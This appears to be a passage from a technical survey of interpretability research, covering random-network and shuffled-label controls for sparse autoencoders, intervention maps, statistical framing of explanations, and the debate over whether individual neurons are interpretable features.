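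The probes show how much information about the board was available. If the random network's score is set to 0 percent and the probe's to 100 percent, the chess SAEs scored 43 percent on coverage and 87 percent on reconstruction.

A random network doesn't control for everything. Shi and colleagues point out that SAEs on the chess model's first layer had a reconstruction score of 0.52, although probes found little information about the board there. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, and excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01. Probes also need controls. A probe for castling rights scored 0.89 on a random network because these rights correlate with the move number and the notation.

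Heap and colleagues suggest why random networks do so much better on language than on board games. A concept in language often corresponds to a rare word, so the input already contains it in sparse form. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the list of moves. A random network can preserve information about a word in its input, but it doesn't compute the board position from the moves.

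### Autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiments showed that good reconstruction can come from wrong directions, also tested SAEs on trained language models. They left the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. One control froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder weights at theirs. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The rest of the SAE trained as usual in each control.

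The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is for a classifier that uses the one or five best latents. The editing score comes from RAVEL. For example, RAVEL replaces latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
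|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability (0.87 in the abstract), compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs and that the standard scores can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

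The word "match" is too strong, because the headline comparison takes the best control for each score. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did poorly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse at probing. In tests across three layers of two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

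The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues show that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. But a latent doesn't have to reach the feature to point partly toward it. Suppose *w*₀ is a latent's starting direction and *d* is a feature direction perpendicular to it. The latent can move to

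$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,d$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.02. Even when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowered the editing score only to 0.68, a latent could still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. The fully frozen decoder is therefore the better control for learned directions, and its editing score was clearly lower than that of the trained SAE.

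The automated interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still trains its encoder, so a good score is weak evidence about its decoder directions. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a stricter control for this score, and about 30 percent of its latents still scored above 0.7. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with a describable concept by chance.

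Controls with random directions do clearly worse when a test limits how many latents it can change. Shi and colleagues describe such a test from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). It uses sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Anna". The test measures whether changing a few latents has the same effect as replacing the activation with one from a different sentence. The control, an SAE with a frozen decoder, did markedly worse than trained SAEs.

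The limit on the number of changes is a likely reason. By a rough calculation, the closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given direction. One such latent can therefore produce only about 1 percent of the desired change, measured by squared length, whereas a latent with the right direction can produce all of it. RAVEL learns which latents to replace and can choose many, so it has no such limit. But it barely separated trained SAEs from controls at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where all of them scored close to 0.5, so its scores need to be checked at each site.

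### Geometry from random labels

Hierarchical geometry can also appear without any learned hierarchy. Park and colleagues predicted that parent concepts are perpendicular to their refinements. They also described a category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a polytope with one corner for each value. Critics found that both patterns appear even with random concept labels.

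High-dimensional geometry explains the polytopes. Random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The distance between two random vectors of length 1 is

$$\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

which is 1.41, give or take about 1 percent. Four random vectors are therefore almost equally far apart and form a nearly regular tetrahedron. More generally, any set of *k* points forms a polytope with *k* corners unless they happen to lie in a flat space of fewer than *k* − 1 dimensions. Finding a polytope with one corner for each category thus tells a researcher almost nothing about the model.

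The control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis, including the step that estimates each concept's vector. In Park and colleagues' data, this control separated real from shuffled data only after they estimated each category from a separate sample of its words. The evidence for learned geometry is the difference between the real and shuffled results rather than the perpendicular vectors themselves.

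A researcher could also measure something that random labels don't produce. If a model arranges concepts in a tree, "mammal" should be closer to "bird" than to "vehicle". Random vectors of equal length give nearly equal distances for both pairs, so a consistent difference well above 1 percent would be evidence of structure. The difference might still come from how often the words occur together, as Nava and Wyart argue for hierarchies in general.

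### Maps that can fit any algorithm

To test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They run the network on one input, replace the part of the activations that the map assigns to a variable with the same part from a run on a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of these swaps in which it does.

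Most researchers have used linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any invertible map and proved that almost any network then matches any algorithm perfectly. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation produces each possible output.

Suppose a random network gives four inputs the activations 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, and the algorithm has a variable that should be 1 for the second and fourth inputs and 0 for the others. No single threshold separates the two groups, but a flexible enough map can assign each activation the right value. After a swap, the inverse of the map can return whichever activation makes the network give the predicted output. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than a distinct number for each input.

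Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. With nonlinear maps, randomly initialized language models matched the algorithm with 100 percent accuracy on sentence completions such as the one about Anna and Tom. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched it, even though they can't do the task. In small random networks on another task, the accuracy was over 80 percent. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map is informative about the network even when the accuracy isn't.

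Restricting the map to linear functions avoids trivial matches, but it assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so the test could miss a magnitude code like the one Csordás and colleagues found in a small recurrent network. A sensible control is to fit maps of the same family and complexity to a random network, and to count only the trained network's advantage over the random one as evidence.

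Even a linear swap can mislead by creating an activation that the network never produces itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which natural activations fill a disk of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the disk. Swapping coordinates can produce points outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. The paper also reports measurements of three common methods on trained models, including SAE reconstruction and linear alignment maps. In each case, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

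An unnatural activation is harmless if its unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. If the activation is *h* + *v*, where *v* is the unnatural part, and *W* is the next weight matrix, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* whenever *Wv* = 0. But the unnatural part can also trigger a computation that plays no role in normal operation and happens to give the predicted output. The experiment would then seem to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

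Experiments on manifolds can produce activations that may never occur on real text. When Engels and colleagues moved an activation around the circle of weekdays, for example, they set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. A researcher can check for this problem by comparing the distance between changed and natural activations with the distance among natural ones. Grant and colleagues also adapted a training penalty that keeps changed activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the mismatch without making the intervention less accurate.

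### The same function with different representations

Some misleading geometry comes from networks that have learned their task perfectly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, which compute

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$$

The hidden activation vector is *h* = *W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but turns *h* into *Qh*.

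For example, if both weight matrices are the identity, the network copies its input, and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular hidden vectors. If *Q* leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), the cosine between the hidden vectors rises from 0 to 0.71, but the outputs stay the same because the second layer undoes the change. A researcher who looked only at the hidden layer would describe these two networks differently.

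Braun and colleagues give an extreme example, using a task in which a network learns where items belong in a tree of categories. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors formed the outline of an elephant. Learning a hierarchy therefore doesn't force a network to have hierarchical geometry.

With additional constraints, the training data can fully determine the similarities among the hidden vectors. Among all perfect solutions, those that minimize the combined size of the hidden activations and the second layer's weights have hidden similarities that reflect the tree. Minimizing the size of all the weights instead gives hidden similarities that mix the tree with the similarities among the inputs. In both cases, the solutions differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden vectors.

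Braun and colleagues prove that a network's hidden layer must reflect the task if the network is robust to noise in its weights, but need not if the network is only robust to noisy inputs or generalizes well. Simulations with nonlinear networks agreed with these results. Geometry that reflects the task may therefore be better evidence of the pressures on the weights during training than of what the network computes. Anyone who trains a small network to see which code a task produces should vary the weight penalty and the starting weights, and check whether the geometry stays the same.

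Trained networks can also represent some features more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to importance. Lampinen and colleagues found that activations over-represent features that are easy to compute. Suppose a network uses an easy feature and a hard one equally, but the easy one has a variance of 9 in the activations and the hard one a variance of 1. An SAE that misses the hard feature entirely can still explain 90 percent of the variance. If the easy features in a real network also tend to be represented linearly, a linear method could score well while missing the harder features, which might be represented nonlinearly.

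Changing each part of an activation and measuring the effect avoids this bias. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that split a language model's concept vectors into two parts. One part, a sparse sum of directions chosen for their effect on the model's output, held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping this part for the corresponding part of another concept's vector brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the other part, which held over 90 percent of the variance, did so in only 5 percent. The experiment used proprietary models, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

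### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general framework for these controls. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for chance findings.

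The paper includes a similar demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Many components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the random activations also did better than chance, and this result is harder to dismiss because the activations contain information about the words. To find out what training added to a network, researchers have to compare a probe's performance on the trained network with its performance on a random one, rather than with chance.

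The paper treats an explanation as an estimate, which can be wrong or uncertain like any other. Researchers should state which questions *q* about the network the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation *e* they allow, and how they measure error. An explanation's expected error is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where *D* measures the difference between the two answers. The lowest error that any allowed explanation can reach shows whether the theory is adequate at all. For the linear representation hypothesis, it would be the error of the best explanation that uses only linear features.

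Several explanations can fit with equally low error, as happens with sums of polytopes. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of only the one the method returned. Asking more questions, especially with new kinds of intervention, can narrow the set. If some explanation fits perfectly, dropping questions can never narrow it.

To decide whether a result exceeds what a control produces, a researcher can repeat the control *B* times with new random draws. If *b* of these draws score at least as well as the real network, the *p*-value is

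$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

With a single random network, *p* can't be lower than 1/2, however large the gap. With 20, it can fall to 1/21, or 0.048. The chess result of 0.48 against 0.11 is convincing because the gap is large, not because of a formal test.

Repeating a control with shuffled labels or rotated activations takes little compute because it needs no new training. Repeating one that uses SAEs on random networks takes much more, because each random network needs a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so training 20 would take about ten days.

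*The Dead Salmons* lists several controls, which test different alternative explanations.

| Control | What it preserves | Likely source of a result that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights in the whole network | architecture and input text | the text or the architecture |
| Random weights in one block of layers | the other trained layers | the other layers |
| Random rotation of the activations | all distances and angles | geometry that doesn't depend on single neurons |
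| Shuffled labels | activations and group sizes | the way the analysis groups examples |
| Partly trained network | architecture and early learning | early training |

A result that survives a control isn't always a failure. Linear features, for example, should survive a rotation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. A network with linear features and one with curved features could both pass it, so telling them apart requires controls built from the rival theory.

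## Deciding which theory fits a real network

Every generator has settings that its theory does not specify, so a match with a real network may reflect tuning rather than the theory. A fairer test is to divide the network's statistics into two groups, fit each generator's settings to one group, and compare how well the fitted generators predict the other.

### Fitting some statistics and predicting others

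Call the fitted statistics *C* and the held-back ones *T*. The score of theory *A* is the probability that it gives to *T* after the fit:

$$P(T \mid C, A) = \int P(T \mid \psi, A)\, p(\psi \mid C, A)\, d\psi$$

The integral averages over all settings ψ that are still plausible after the fit. It therefore penalizes a theory's flexibility only where the fit has not narrowed the settings.

Researchers can estimate the score by simulation. They draw settings that reproduce *C* to within measurement error, run the generator once for each draw, and count how often *T* comes out close to the real network's value. If it does in 120 of 200 runs, the estimate is 0.60.

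The held-back statistics shouldn't follow from the fitted ones. An SAE's reconstruction error at 8,000 latents largely determines its error at 16,000, so predicting one after fitting the other barely tests a theory. The held-back statistics also shouldn't be ones that the method produces for any network. For example, an SAE trained to have many latents, few of them active, will yield many directions and sparse activity whatever the network contains. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that many directions, little overlap and sparse activity are at most necessary for the hypothesis, which also requires the directions to match concepts that people recognize. They trained SAEs on vision models and found that standard measures of SAE quality correlated neither with one another nor with how well a language model could describe the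 latents.

Before applying the whole procedure to the real network, the researcher can test it on data sampled from each generator, treating each sample's origin as unknown. If the procedure picks the manifold theory for half of the samples from the linear generator, the same result on a language model is weak evidence for that theory.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know how one layer of a language model represents the days of the week. The candidate structures are a separate direction for each day, a circle, and a tree that splits weekdays from weekend days. The researcher fits each structure's generator to the average distance between days and the scatter of inputs around each day's average, then uses it to predict three other observations. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

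| Observation | Separate directions | Circle | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe names the day correctly on 99% of inputs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The best plane holds 75% to 95% of the variance between days | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Sunday is about as similar to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.015 | 0.456 | 0.007 |
| Probability, if all three were equally likely beforehand | 3.2% | 95.3% | 1.5% |

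The probe's success does not help choose between the theories, because it multiplies every column by 0.95 and so leaves the final probabilities unchanged. The similarity of Sunday to Monday is strong evidence against the tree but does not distinguish between the other two theories. Only the plane's share of the variance distinguishes them, by a factor of 0.60/0.02, or 30.

That factor depends on the range of bending that the circle theory allowed in advance. If the theory had given equal probability to every share between 33 and 100 percent, its likelihood would be 20/67, or 0.30, and its advantage over separate directions would fall from 30 to 15.

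Multiplying the rows assumes that the observations are independent given the theory. Measuring the plane's share again in the next layer would add little evidence, because most of the activation vector passes unchanged from one layer to the next. The percentages are also relative to the theories on the list. The circle theory would still have the highest percentage if all three theories predicted badly, as long as the other two did worse, so the researcher has to check the top theory's predictions separately.

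This conclusion applies only to the days of the week in one layer. The same network could place days on a circle and give each famous person a separate direction. The question for the whole network is therefore how much of its activity each form describes, rather than which form is true.

### What the failures of autoencoders show

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the disappointing results of SAEs on language models to the SAEs and their training, since SAEs also fail on the linear features of SynthSAEBench. Bhalla and colleagues instead argue that many of the failures arise because single directions match curved features poorly.

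They mostly mean different failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to patterns that their benchmark shares with language models, such as the gap between SAEs and supervised probes.

According to Bhalla and colleagues, dictionaries can be unstable because separate training runs can tile a curve in different but equally valid ways. They say steering through a single latent can be weak or brittle because it pushes the activation off the curve, and a latent can be hard to describe because it covers one patch of the curve and makes little sense without its neighbours.

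SynthSAEBench has no text and no later layers, so it can't reproduce the problems with steering or descriptions, and it can't be used to defend the linear hypothesis against those two objections. Instability, however, does occur in linear data. Choi and colleagues found that SAEs trained on linear features differed across seeds when they recovered the features badly.

Both explanations can be right, because SAEs can fail on linear features and curvature can cause other failures. A failure that both theories predict does not favour either. To use SAE failures as evidence for manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues would need to show that curved features produce failures that a linear generator with fitted settings does not produce, or larger failures than it produces.

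Steering is one way to separate the explanations. If the days lie on a circle, even a latent with exactly the right direction can steer weakly. Suppose the circle has radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), and a latent has exactly Tuesday's direction. Adding it to Monday at strength 2 gives (2.25, 1.56), which is 2.7 times as long as a natural activation and has turned only 35 of the 51 degrees from Monday to Tuesday. A linear reading along Monday's direction is still 86 percent of the reading along Tuesday's. It would be 50 percent if the days had separate perpendicular directions.

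A researcher could steer with the SAE's latent and then with a direction estimated from labeled examples of Tuesday. If the labeled direction works much better, the SAE learned an inaccurate direction, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect. If the labeled direction works no better but moving the activation around the circle works better, the geometry is more likely the cause.

The theories' predictions differ more clearly when an activation is moved in a straight line from Monday to Wednesday. If each day has its own direction, the midpoint is half Monday and half Wednesday, with nothing along Tuesday's direction. On the circle, the midpoint is (0.39, 0.49), which points exactly at Tuesday, and a linear readout gives Tuesday 0.62 and the other two days 0.39 each. On the tree, Monday and Wednesday still score higher than Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from Wednesday to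 Thursday and saw the model's probabilities change smoothly. That result doesn't separate the theories, because probabilities would also change smoothly between neighbouring days if each day had its own direction.

When dictionaries are unstable, it is useful to compare the spaces that groups of latents span. Suppose two SAEs each capture a circle with four latents, but one set is rotated by 45 degrees from the other. Each latent's best match in the other SAE has a cosine of only 0.71, yet both groups span the same plane. If the seven days of the week had separate directions instead, two SAEs that preserved them would also share a space, but it would need six dimensions to hold the differences between days. Researchers should therefore check the dimensions of the spaces as well as how closely they agree, and run the same comparison on a linear generator with equally unstable SAEs.

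### Synthetic activations in GPT-2

Most comparisons between generators and real networks have tested one theory at a time. Engels and colleagues compared two generators with Gemma, but both were linear.

Another approach is to feed synthetic activations to the real network and test whether it responds to them as it does to its own. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. For each of 1,000 ten-token prompts, they moved the last token's activation at an early layer of GPT-2 small toward a target in 100 equal steps. After each step they measured how far the final layer's activation had shifted. The shift was typically small at first and then rose sharply, and they recorded the step at which it rose fastest.

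The targets were real activations from other prompts, random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, or sums of SAE latents. The baseline sums replaced each active latent with another that fires about equally often. The structured sums also copied the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others.

| Target | Average step of fastest change | Difference from real targets |
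|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Structured sum of latents | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Baseline sum of latents | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 1,000 trials of each kind, a gap above about 0.06 is unlikely to arise by chance, so GPT-2 responded differently even to the structured sums.

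Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations are not a mere "bag of SAE latents" and that the relationships between latents matter. But the structured method has an advantage because it picks a strongest latent that resembles the one in the starting activation. This puts the target closer to the start, and a closer target produces an earlier jump. When the team divided the whole distance to each target into 100 steps, structured sums differed from real activations by 0.22, baseline sums by 0.27, and sums of latents chosen entirely at random by 0.19. With distance accounted for, these results do not support the claim that copying the cosines makes the sums more realistic, although all three kinds of sum were much closer to real activations than random points were (0.62).

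A further test moved the synthetic activations in random directions. Real activations sit in a plateau, a region in which small changes hardly affect the final layer. Plateaus were least pronounced around the baseline sums, and about as pronounced around the structured sums as around random points. Errors in the SAE's reconstructions explained little of the difference between synthetic and real activations.

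This study comes close to fitting some statistics and predicting others. The team matched the latents' frequencies, strengths and some of their cosines, but the resulting sums didn't predict the plateaus. This is evidence against a linear generator with those settings, but not against the linear hypothesis in general, because the sums ignored which latents occur together and the team had no sums of manifolds to compare them with. The results also cover only one layer of one small model.

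### A role-and-filler code fitted to language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fit rival codes directly to a network's activations with a method called DISCOVER. Their starting point is that a plain sum of word vectors can't record order, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. Their proposed code, the tensor product representation, splits each piece of information into a filler, such as "cats", and a role, such as "subject":

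$$a = W \sum_i (f_i \otimes r_i) + b$$

Here *fᵢ* is the filler's vector and *rᵢ* is the role's vector. The product ⊗ multiplies every number in *fᵢ* by every number in *rᵢ*, giving a table. *W* and *b* turn the sum of these tables into an activation vector. For example, let A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). The sequence AB becomes a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while BA becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding A and B without roles gives (1, 1) for both sequences.

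The role-and-filler code is still a sum of vectors, one for each pair of filler and role, so it is a restricted case of the linear form. For 26 letters in six positions, a linear code could use 156 unrelated vectors, but the role-and-filler code has to build all 156 from 26 letter vectors, six position vectors and a shared *W*.

DISCOVER trains such a code to imitate a network's activations, then feeds the imitations to the rest of the network in place of the originals. The score is the share of inputs for which the output is still entirely correct. McCoy and colleagues first tested four types of small network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. A code without positions failed. Roles that count positions from both ends worked best, with an average accuracy of at least 0.973 for every type and task.

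More roles mean more adjustable numbers, so the team checked whether this flexibility alone explained the success of counting positions from both ends. That scheme needs 21 roles. A rival scheme, in which a letter's role is the pair of letters around it, needs 729 but did worse in every case.

McCoy and colleagues then studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They replaced its activations in all 25 layers for every input token whose activation varied between prompts. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own. The designed roles also did better than roles based on positions counted from both ends. There were more designed roles than positional ones in five tasks, but in the logic task the designed roles did better with fewer, 1,772 compared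 with 1,956.

The team also edited single pairs by subtracting one pair's vector and adding another's. For instance, in a sentence about economists who stopped polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, which should make the model respond as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3 percent of the time.

One experiment shows how to choose between two codes that both fit, one based on word order and the other on grammatical roles. Moving an adjective from the fifth word to the eighth takes it from a phrase about the subject to the object in one sentence, and from the object to a phrase about the object in another. If the model stores only word order, the edit computed for one sentence should work in the other. In the clearest case, the matching edits always worked and the edits swapped between the sentences never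 did. In the least clear case, the matching edits worked at least 98 percent of the time and the swapped ones 39 and 61 percent. Grammatical roles therefore affect the model's behaviour, but word order may also matter.

A good fit does not show that a network builds its pairs from shared parts. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks of known structure. One used a role-and-filler code, and the other used a separate random vector for each pair. DISCOVER imitated both networks well when trained on all the pairs. When the team held some pairs out of training, DISCOVER still succeeded on the first network but failed completely on the second.

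On trained networks, the researchers compared accuracy on held-back pairs with 1/*n*!, the chance of putting *n* unfamiliar fillers in the right places by guessing. Almost all the networks did clearly better, though GPT-OSS on arithmetic was an exception. The result for language models depended on a penalty that discourages DISCOVER from memorizing each pair separately. On three models, the penalty raised validation accuracy from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90. The researchers chose its strength using different held-back pairs from those in the final test, which makes the result more convincing.

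This evidence counts against a linear code in which every pair has an unrelated direction, but it leaves other codes possible. The magnitude code that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks also has the role-and-filler form, with a single number as each role: 1 for the first symbol, β for the second and β² for the third. Success with DISCOVER therefore doesn't show whether a network uses a magnitude code or a subspace for each position. The tests used discrete items (words, numbers and letters), so they don't show whether features such as temperature lie on curves.

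High accuracy doesn't show that an imitation resembles the real activations. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activation on the final period. The decoder correctly reconstructed 71 percent of complex sentences from the real activations of a middle layer and 96 percent from DISCOVER's imitations. They take this as a sign that the model has an imperfect version of the code. But DISCOVER builds its imitation from the correct words and positions, so it can supply information that the real activation has partly lost.

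### The case for single neurons

Generators such as SynthSAEBench assume that features overlap and don't line up with neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for this assumption. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. It concerns the hidden units of a network's MLP layers, which sit between its attention layers. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90 percent of these had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an older model.

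According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to mix concepts grow by association. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata attributes the confusing last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 to flaws in the architecture. After ordinary improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

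Other teams have found support for studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels, but adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

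Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, there would still be superposition in the activation vectors that most SAEs are trained on. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons with several meanings are only one possible result of superposition. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the main activation vector. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, so 36,864 of these vectors lie in a space of 768 dimensions. Most of them have to overlap, because there are 48 per dimension, more than twice the ratio in SynthSAEBench.

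A builder could take the directions from the network's own weights instead of drawing them at random, and copy the firing patterns from recorded neuron activity. This would replace several guessed settings with measured ones. A generator for the hidden units themselves would not need superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the hidden units could test whether individual neurons are the features. If they are, each decoder direction should have one coordinate near 1. In a random direction among 3,072 neurons, the largest coordinate is about 0.07. The test would also require running the same SAE on a network with random weights, because the activation function works on each neuron separately and could make the neuron axes stand out before any learning.

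The percentage of legible neurons also depends on which activations the researcher counts. Cammarata acknowledges that including weak activations tends to add related meanings. In a network with superposition, interference would appear mainly as weak activations, so a threshold that removes them could hide the superposition.

Replies to the essay have questioned how far the result extends. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) kept only the most active 8 percent of neurons in the parts of a Qwen model that each token used, apart from one part that is always on. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within that limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent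 in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons, but a full account of one prediction involves many more neurons.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the researchers used. A neuron may look simple on ordinary text and behave differently on nonsense, on patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, or on attempts to bypass its safeguards. The post suggests checking whether a description of a neuron predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. That is the same demand as for any theory of representation, with unfamiliar texts as the held-back data.

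Neurons that are each easy to interpret can together represent a curved feature, as the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 do by covering the full circle of orientations. To tell such a circle from a set of unrelated neurons, a researcher could check whether neurons for neighbouring values fire together and whether the vectors they add to the activation lie close to one plane.
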